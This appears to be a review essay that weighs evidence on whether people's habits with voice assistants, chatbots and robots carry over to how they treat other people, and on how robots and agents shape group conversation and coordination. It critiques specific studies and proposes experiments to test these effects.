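Parents often worry that children who bark orders at a smart speaker will do the same to people. Guingrich and Graziano rely heavily on a study by Garg and Sengupta, who followed 18 families with a voice assistant for an average of 58 weeks. Garg and Sengupta reported that children often unintentionally carried the aggressive tone of their loud commands into conversations with friends and family. One parent said that her son shouted when she wasn't listening because he thought she would respond to shouting, as Google did.

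This is the longest study of the question, but the recordings were of children talking to the device, so the claim about friends and family presumably rests on interviews. The study did not include families without an assistant for comparison. Children also shouted at inattentive parents before smart speakers existed, so the habit may not come from using the device.

Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, looked directly for carry-over. A talking character on a tablet, controlled by a hidden researcher, told 22 children aged 5 to 10 that it sometimes slowed down and that they could say "bungo" to speed it up. It then slowed to a fifth of its normal speaking rate. After the children had learned the word, other speakers slowed down in the same way without mentioning it. The researchers also asked parents to repeat this at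 home within a day.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A different character on the tablet | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| A parent at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The children did use a command learned from a device when talking to people, but mostly to people they knew well. They used it matter-of-factly with the characters, while 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent in the laboratory did so playfully, and several parents called it an inside joke. One boy asked his mother, "Why are you acting like part of the robots?" Only two of those 13 also said it to the researcher, and most children waited politely while she dragged out her question.

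This fits the objection about separate settings better than the idea that children treat a talking machine and a person alike. But the researcher always came after the parent, so the children may have tired of the joke by then. Also, no group learned the word from a person, and children might repeat any silly new word, whether they learned it from a machine or a person. Guingrich and Graziano cite the experiment as evidence that an aggressive tone spreads from devices to people, but Hiniker and colleagues taught a harmless word and didn't measure aggression. Hiniker told the technology news site GeekWire that assistants might still influence children's habits in subtle ways.

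Whether politeness spreads is even less clear. Some researchers have called for assistants with a "politeness mode", but Hiniker's experiment can't show whether a child who has to say "please" to a speaker says it more often to people. The most encouraging evidence comes from deliberate teaching. Hiniker and colleagues mention a study by Tanaka and colleagues in which autistic people who practised social skills with a specially designed agent became more skilful in their interactions than those who didn't. But that agent was meant to teach people how to behave with others, which makes it quite different from an assistant that happens to tolerate rudeness.

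### After blaming, helping or being cheated

Experiments with adults are larger but mostly take place in one sitting. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), people who had just used ChatGPT wrote an email to an imagined subordinate who admitted skipping a required test before a product launch. Those who had blamed ChatGPT for its performance expressed more negative emotion than those who had encouraged it to feel proud (2.21 against 1.38, p = 0.032). If the groups were the same size, d is about 0.7, a fairly large effect.

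People who took their frustration out on ChatGPT did not then write gentler emails than people who had praised it, which is evidence against the idea that venting relieves frustration. But the comparison doesn't show whether blaming made people harsher or praising made them kinder. A passing mood could also explain the result. Someone who has just scolded a program may still be cross a minute later without having formed a habit, and may be pleasant the next morning.

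According to Guingrich and Graziano, Velez and colleagues led 184 people to believe that their partner in a video game was either a person or a computer, then had them exchange game credits with a human stranger. Among people whose partner had been helpful, those who thought it was a computer expected less in return from the stranger and gave less than those who thought it was human. So good treatment spread less readily when people didn't see a human mind behind it, as the schema account predicts. But calling a partner human also changes beliefs about who benefits and who might be owed a favour.

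*AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern for bad treatment. In its experiments, either an AI or a person gave participants an unfair share of money or work. Participants could then punish a different person, who had acted selfishly, at a cost to themselves. In the first experiment, with 499 people, 11.7% of those treated unfairly by the AI chose to punish the selfish person, compared with 18.7% of those treated unfairly by a human. In the last, with 1,004 people and real consequences, the figures were 64.0% and 77.4%. Two experiments in between, one a year before ChatGPT's release and one a year after, found differences of about ten percentage points.

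Zhang and colleagues count such punishment as prosocial, because the punisher pays to uphold fairness. They found that people blamed an unfair AI less than an equally unfair human, and so had less desire to punish injustice afterwards. They conclude that unfair AI makes people indifferent to bad behaviour. But because the study compared an unfair AI with an unfair human, the AI may have had no effect, and the human may have made people angry enough to punish the next offender. In that case the results would show that people's experiences with machines carry over less than their experiences with one another. Adding a group that first received a fair share would help to settle the question.

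Guingrich and Graziano looked for carry-over in their 21-day Replika trial, which found no overall effect on social health. They fitted a model in which wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as more humanlike, which in turn leads it to affect their relationships more. The indirect effect is the product of the two links:

0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

This was over half of the total association between wanting company and reported impact, and it was statistically significant. The corresponding figure in the group that played word games was only 0.02, so the researchers concluded that the pathway was specific to the chatbot.

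The difference came almost entirely from the first link, between wanting company and seeing the chatbot or game as humanlike. The link that matters for carry-over, from humanlikeness to reported impact, was 0.31 for word games, nearly the same as for Replika. Word games are unlikely to have activated anyone's schema for a conscious being, so this link may only reflect that people who give high ratings to one thing also give high ratings to others.

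### Seeing people as more like machines

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, propose that seeing a mind in AI can also do harm without anyone practising a habit. When people judge two things to be alike, their ratings of them can move closer together, which psychologists call assimilation. Suppose someone rates the humanness of people at 95 out of 100 and that of AI at 40. An AI that seems to have emotions might raise her rating of AI to 50, but also lower her rating of people to 93.

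*Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes five main experiments on whether seeing machines as having humanlike minds leads people to see others as less human. In the first, 195 people watched the humanoid robot Atlas either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more mind to it and were more willing to support harsh treatment of employees, such as replacing hot meals with shakes and making staff wear tracking devices. In another, with 651 people, reading about an AI therapist that responds to subtle emotions led people to see others as less human, but reading about an AI that makes medical diagnoses did not.

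Two experiments included choices with money at stake. In one, participants read about poor working conditions at Amazon, and those who also read that AI has remarkable emotional abilities were more likely to choose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one. In the other, people who read about an emotionally skilled virtual assistant were less likely to donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of human customer service staff. The gift card result is weak evidence, because praise for AI might also make a technology company more appealing. The donation result is more convincing, though some people may have thought that such a capable assistant left the staff with less to do.

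The effect reversed when the robot had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision. People who saw that robot dance then rated humans as more human, presumably because they contrasted themselves with it. Kim and McGill therefore think the harm comes from machines that seem close but not quite equal to people. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports across four studies that people who tend to anthropomorphise things also tend to dehumanise other people, but a correlation can't show that one tendency causes the other.

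The two accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for a user who is always kind to an assistant she thinks is conscious. Guingrich and Graziano would expect her to become kinder to people, while Kim and McGill would expect her to see people as slightly less human. Kim and McGill's participants only watched or read about AI, so their experiments couldn't show which effect would be stronger after months of friendly conversation.

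### Do customer service chatbots make people talk like machines?

In August 2026, news sites reported that customer service chatbots were making people more robotic. The reports were based on a paper in the journal *AI & Society* by researchers including the marketing scholars Inci Toral-Manson and Selcen Ozturkcan, who coined the term "robotoid humanness". *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the three stages they propose. A customer enters what feels like a social encounter, the system builds a distorted statistical picture of her, and she gradually adapts to fit it. For example, if short, literal sentences get her a refund, she may start to feel that this is the right way to talk.

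The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* says that the research "has found" this effect, but then describes a framework. IBM's *Are chatbots changing how you talk* points out that the paper behind it isn't a study and didn't measure the change. People do write more bluntly to AI than to one another, and ChatGPT users drift towards its style, but that evidence concerns how people talk to machines. To test whether these habits carry over to people, researchers would need to record how customers speak to human staff or friends before and after several weeks of dealing with chatbots.

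### Voice, body and time

The table shows how far each piece of research went towards measuring carry-over.

| Research | Did it measure treatment of people? | Did it compare voice or a robot with text? | How long did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and Sengupta | Apparently through interviews | No | 58 weeks on average |
| Hiniker and colleagues | Yes, use of one word | No | About a day |
| *How Human is AI?* | Only an imagined employee | No | One session |
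| Velez and colleagues | Yes, in a game | No | One session |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, in a game | No | One session |
| Guingrich and Graziano's trial | Only self-reported effects | No | 21 days, with a survey four weeks later |
| Kim and McGill | Yes, opinions and small choices | No | One session |
| The *AI & Society* paper | No | No | No measurements |

None of this research shows whether a voice or a body makes carry-over more likely. Kim and McGill found effects with both robots and software, but they didn't present the same AI in both forms. A useful trial would have people give the same assistant the same kinds of instructions for several months, some by typing, some by speaking and some by speaking to it in a robot body. Relatives or colleagues who didn't know the trial's purpose could rate participants' manners before, during and some months after the trial.

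Such a trial would need one more group, because speaking to a machine could affect how people speak to each other even if they don't see a mind in it. Someone who shouts at a speaker gets practice at shouting that someone who types doesn't. The extra group could give spoken commands to lights and a thermostat that never answer. If they ended up as curt with their families as the people who talked to an assistant, the habit of giving orders aloud would be enough to explain the effect, without the schema for a conscious being.

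## How does a robot or speaking agent change the way a group works together?

A machine can also change how people treat each other while they use it together. Suppose a user's sister visits, and the two talk at the kitchen table with the robot between them. The robot might give them something to laugh about, or interrupt just as one is about to apologise. Researchers have studied such effects mostly among strangers working on a task, where they can record who speaks to whom and for how long.

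### A robot that admitted its mistakes

In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Sebo and colleagues, 2020), 51 groups of three people played 30 rounds of a railway-building game with a small humanoid robot. Each player had to lay the shortest track across a tablet, and if one player failed, the whole group failed the round. The researchers rigged the game so that every player, including the robot, failed twice, but the human players didn't realise this and felt responsible.

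Each group interacted with one of three versions of the robot. At the end of each round, the vulnerable version told a joke or a personal story, or admitted an error ("Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round"). The neutral version stated a fact, such as how many rounds the group had completed, and the third version stayed silent.

| Average per person | Vulnerable robot | Neutral robot | Silent robot |
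|---|---|---|---|
| Total time spent talking | 254 seconds | 124 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Inequality in shares of the group's talk (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Imbalance between the two human partners (0 to 1) | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

People with the vulnerable robot talked about twice as much as people with either of the other robots (p = 0.001 and 0.004). They directed about 88% of their talk at their human teammates rather than at the robot. They also talked more as the game went on. Their talking time per round grew by 0.13 seconds more each round than it did with the neutral robot, which adds up to nearly four seconds by the last round, but its growth did not differ significantly from that in the silent robot's groups. Most of the growth came from replies to other people.

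The second row of the table measures how far each person's share of the talk was from a third:

inequality = 1.5 × |person's share − ⅓|

A score of 0.14 means that someone did either about 43% or about 24% of the talking, and 0.25 means they did either 50% or 17%. Groups with either talking robot therefore shared the conversation more evenly than groups with the silent one. The third row shows how evenly each person divided their attention between their two human teammates. Only the difference between the vulnerable and silent robots was significant.

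In comments after the game, people in groups with the vulnerable robot described their group as positive and fun more often than people in groups with either of the other versions. They called it quiet less often than people with the neutral robot did, but they were no more likely to call it supportive. Five of the 12 comparisons were significant, with p between 0.01 and 0.04. That is more than chance would usually produce, but the evidence for any single difference isn't strong.

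The differences between the three versions of the experiment must have come from what the robot said, or from the fact that it spoke, because the same robot was in the room each time. Its presence alone can't explain them, although Traeger and colleagues suggest that the "mere presence" of a robot that communicates may make a group's conversation more even. We can't tell from the experiment whether the robot's body made its words more effective, because no group heard the same remarks from a loudspeaker or read them on a screen.

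The vulnerable remarks also combined several kinds of comment. The jokes alone might have got people talking, or the apologies might have made it easier for players to speak when they had just let the group down. The article reports how people talked, but not whether the groups that talked more built better railways.

### How an assistant's words spread

In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) studied a voice with no body. Twenty teams (69 people) spent 40 minutes on a video call solving a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. Every five to seven minutes, they heard a clue from an "AI" assistant, which was actually a set of recordings and couldn't answer them. The researchers randomly varied whether the clues were helpful and whether an actor or a text-to-speech program voiced them.

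The puzzle had many odd symbols with no agreed names, so teams had to invent their own. One team called the gems "diamonds" all seven times it mentioned them in the first 15 minutes. After the assistant said "gems", the team used "gem" in its next eight mentions. Another team trusted its assistant but kept saying "heartbreak" for a curse that the assistant called "quadruple bypass".

Teammates settle on shared words anyway, so the researchers compared two changes over the same few minutes:

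spread = change in use of the assistant's word for what it had just mentioned − change in use of its words for other things

If a team's use of the word the assistant had just spoken rose from 40% to 55%, while its use of the assistant's other words rose from 50% to 59%, the spread would be 15 − 9 = 6 percentage points. That was the average for the names of the curses. The published coefficients imply these figures for the four kinds of assistant:

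| | Helpful clues | Unhelpful clues |
|---|---|---|
| Human voice | 15 points | 11 points |
| Synthetic voice | 6 points | −1 point |

Riedl and colleagues write that unhelpful assistants did not affect what teams called the curses, but these figures support that only for the synthetic voice. Teams picked up more of the unhelpful assistant's words when it had a human voice (p < 0.05). However, there were only five teams in each condition and one recording of each kind of voice, so the difference could simply be that the actor's words were easier to make out over a video call.

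The voice had no significant effect on how much people trusted the assistant (p = 0.57), and 77% of them disagreed that it was part of their team. So a team can pick up words from something it regards as an outsider. Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, as one would expect after a clue. Riedl and colleagues accept that written instructions would probably have similar effects, but they worry more about AI because its wording is harder to check in advance.

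Their most intriguing result is about team cohesion. Teams with an unhelpful human voice rarely said "we", and their members disagreed more about how the team worked. Teams with an unhelpful synthetic voice seemed closer than the others. Riedl and colleagues suggest that teammates unite against a bad adviser more easily when it sounds like a machine. The evidence is weak, because one talkative team could have changed the pronoun counts considerably and the test of agreement treats teammates as independent of one another. The test's published figures are also inconsistent, since an F of 5.5 would give a p of about 0.002, not the reported 0.041.

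A companion experiment shows that people can pick up a chatbot's words without hearing a voice. While answering customer complaints, 97 people typed to a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had instructed to be either warm or formal. Each person then had a five-minute face-to-face interview with someone who didn't know which version they had used. The interviewees' utterances contained an average of 3.00 words that their own chatbot had used, compared with 2.79 words that the other version had used (p = 0.0185).

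The difference is about one extra word in every five utterances. Riedl and colleagues describe it as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. A planned comparison of what people wrote before and after using the chatbot found no difference between the two versions (p = 0.442). The two experiments differed in task, length and measure, so they can't show whether spoken words spread further than written words.

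### Bots that couldn't say anything

Some agents have helped groups without using any words. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) describes an online game given to 4,000 people, with 20 players in each game. Each player chose green, orange or purple. Everyone had to end up with a different colour from their neighbours, the players they were connected to, but they could see only their neighbours' colours. Groups often got stuck with two neighbours still matching, even though everyone had made the best choice they could given the colours they saw. To get unstuck, somebody had to make a move that looked wrong.

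In most games, three simple programs, or bots, replaced three people. In some of these games, the bots always chose the colour that caused the fewest clashes. In others, they chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots had many connections, few connections or randomly chosen positions, which made nine kinds of game with bots.

Only one kind of bot clearly helped groups do better than people alone. When well-connected bots chose at random 10% of the time, 17 of 20 groups solved the puzzle within five minutes, with a median time of 103 seconds. Without bots, 20 of 30 groups did, with a median of 232 seconds (p = 0.015). That p-value doesn't meet the threshold under a strict correction for nine comparisons, but an analysis that adjusted for puzzle difficulty gave p = 0.005, which narrowly does. These bots also changed how people played with one another.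 Well-connected players became more willing to try an odd colour, and clashes cleared up even between people with no link to a bot.

The players hadn't heard about the bots, so they presumably took them for people. Shirado and Christakis therefore repeated the best version with 340 more people and labelled the bots. In the supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, they report that groups took 153 seconds with labelled bots and 103 with unlabelled ones. The difference was not significant (p = 0.435), but 20 groups per condition are too few to rule out an effect of labelling.

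In a later experiment, reported in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people play a game in which everyone gains if all contribute, but each person is tempted to hold back. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in who was connected to whom.

### Agents and robots at work

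In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 Americans with either another person or an agent running GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements, typing messages to each other and editing the same text and pictures. The agent could do everything a person could except submit the finished work. Participants did not learn until afterwards whether their partner was a person or an agent.

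People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner, but the share of messages that built rapport or expressed emotion was about 11 percentage points lower. They gave more instructions, made 73% fewer edits to the text and left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs. Human pairs were more likely to apologise for delays, such as when one person went to get coffee, or to discuss choices, such as whether blue was better than green.

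Ju and Aral report that people with an AI partner made 50% more advertisements each than people with a human partner. However, the published figures imply that human pairs made more per team, about 7.7 advertisements (3.8 each) compared with about 5.8 for a person and an AI. A second person added more to a team's output than the agent did, even though human pairs had to agree before submitting anything. Teams with AI wrote better text but chose worse pictures, and their advertisements were more alike.

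Since each team had only two members, the study measures how people talk to an AI, not how colleagues talk to each other when one is present. It does suggest what could be lost if an agent took over a colleague's job. In human pairs, people whose messages were more sociable also made more advertisements, but this pattern did not hold for people with an AI partner. These are only correlations, and pairs whose work is going well may have more time to be friendly.

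Evidence from teams that already work together is more limited. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026), people used an AI agent called Emily before team meetings. They reported that it influenced how they took part, and graphs suggest that team members shared speaking time more evenly. Ju and Aral also summarise research on robots in factories, hospitals and the armed forces, where people adjust their behaviour to how capable and reliable a robot seems. Most of that research concerns physical tasks with clearly divided roles, so it provides little evidence about how co-workers talk to one another.

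### Whether anyone needs to see a mind

Several of these results can be explained without supposing that people think the machine has feelings or intentions. In the colouring game, Shirado and Christakis also replaced the three bots with three positions whose colours were fixed to match a correct solution. Groups solved 18 of 20 of those puzzles, about as many as with the best bots. A fixed colour can help by removing some of the choices people would otherwise get wrong, whatever they think is controlling it.

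A robot can also change how people interact by directing their attention to each other. Cornell University's *MirrorBot* is a robot about four feet tall with two mirrors, placed so that each of two strangers sees herself in one mirror and the other person in the second. In a waiting room, it prompted conversation and playful exchanges. Seeing a stranger's face in a mirror is a reason to smile at her, even for someone who thinks the robot isn't aware of anything. Emily operated before the meeting began, so any effect on the meeting didn't depend on people reacting to a machine in the room.

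The results of the railway game are harder to explain by timing. Both talking robots spoke at the same points and at about the same length, so timing can't explain why groups talked more with the vulnerable one. It might explain why conversation was more even with both robots, since a remark at the end of a round gives everyone a moment to look up from their tablets and gives a quiet player a chance to join in.

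The extra conversation could have come from a change in what seemed acceptable. Once one player has admitted a mistake, the next finds it easier to do the same. People may need to find the robot's apology sincere for this to happen, or they may only need someone to speak up first. The robot also boasted that its soccer team was undefeated, which nobody can have believed. Clark and Fischer would say that the players were playing along with a character. Traeger and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the robot, but the article doesn't relate the answers to how much people talked.

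Ju and Aral's data suggest that beliefs about a partner affect some behaviour more than others. Among people with an AI partner, the 94.5% who recognised it sent about 16 more messages than those who took it for a person, and the sociable share of their messages was about 8 percentage points lower. But both groups did much less of the editing than people in human pairs. People may have edited less simply because the agent had already written the text, and been less friendly because they believed their partner was not a person.

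The comparison is uncertain because at most about 70 people failed to recognise the AI. Participants also answered the question after the task, so their bluntness may have helped them recognise the AI. Someone who gives a partner blunt orders and gets instant, cheerful obedience may work out from that exchange that it is a machine.

### One agent in three forms

Kim, Lee and Mutlu compared text, a voice and a robot with one person at a time, and none of the studies above made that comparison with a group. In the closest study, *Ice-Breaking Technology*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023) left 49 pairs of strangers in a waiting room for ten minutes. Each pair got the same questions, which became gradually more personal, from a humanoid robot, a computer screen or a poster. Both the robot and the screen were always in the room, so that every pair had the same novelties to look at.

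The pairs were most willing to discuss the deeper questions when the robot asked them. But they felt happier and more connected to each other with either the robot or the screen than with the poster. A body may therefore help get people to do something slightly awkward, while a changing display is enough to bring them closer. With about 16 pairs per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the robot and the screen.

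A body might also make people less critical of a selfish agent. In *The Dark Side of Embodiment*, Correia, Gomes and colleagues had each participant play a game with two agents, one generous and one selfish. When the agents were robots rather than agents without bodies, people identified more with the team, but they also judged the selfish agent less harshly and the generous one less favourably. Reviewers pointed out that people met the robots in person, but met the other agents online, where the agents communicated in text. One reviewer also noted that the two robots looked the same, so participants may have expected them to behave alike.

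Seaborn and colleagues (2022) removed one of those problems by giving a humanoid robot and a voice assistant the same AI and voice. Each guided group conversations among older adults. The railway game would allow a fuller test. Groups of three would get the vulnerable or the neutral remarks as text on a shared screen, from a loudspeaker, or from a robot in the loudspeaker's place with the same recorded voice. A chime would draw attention to every remark, because players looking at their tablets might miss the text. The agent would not reply to players, so every group would get the same script. Other groups would play without an agent.

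The most informative figure would be how much more the vulnerable remarks achieve when they come from a robot:

contribution of the body = (V₁ − N₁) − (V₀ − N₀)

V₁ and N₁ are the average talking times with the vulnerable and neutral robots, and V₀ and N₀ are the same averages with the loudspeaker. Comparing the loudspeaker with text in the same way would measure the contribution of the voice. The researchers should also record the groups' scores in the game and test whether people remember the remarks, because the robot may simply be harder to ignore.

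To test whether perceived mind matters, researchers could truthfully tell half the groups that the agent is playing a fixed list of remarks, and tell the others nothing. If the informed groups saw less of a mind in the vulnerable robot but still talked as much as the others, its effect would not depend on perceived mind. Only asking people how much of a mind the agent has would not be enough, because people who enjoyed the game might rate everything about it more highly.

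Such an experiment would have to be large. In Traeger and colleagues' study, the vulnerable remarks added about 140 seconds of talk per person. Suppose the body were responsible for half of that, or 70 seconds. Their results imply that average talking time varies between groups by about 125 seconds, so the number of groups needed for an 80% chance of detecting the body's contribution is roughly:

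groups per version = 4 × (2.8 × 125 ÷ 70)² = 100

With three forms and two scripts, that comes to 600 groups, or 1,800 people, before adding groups with no agent or varying what people know about the agent. Dropping the text version would reduce the total to 1,200 people, still about eight times as many as played the original game.
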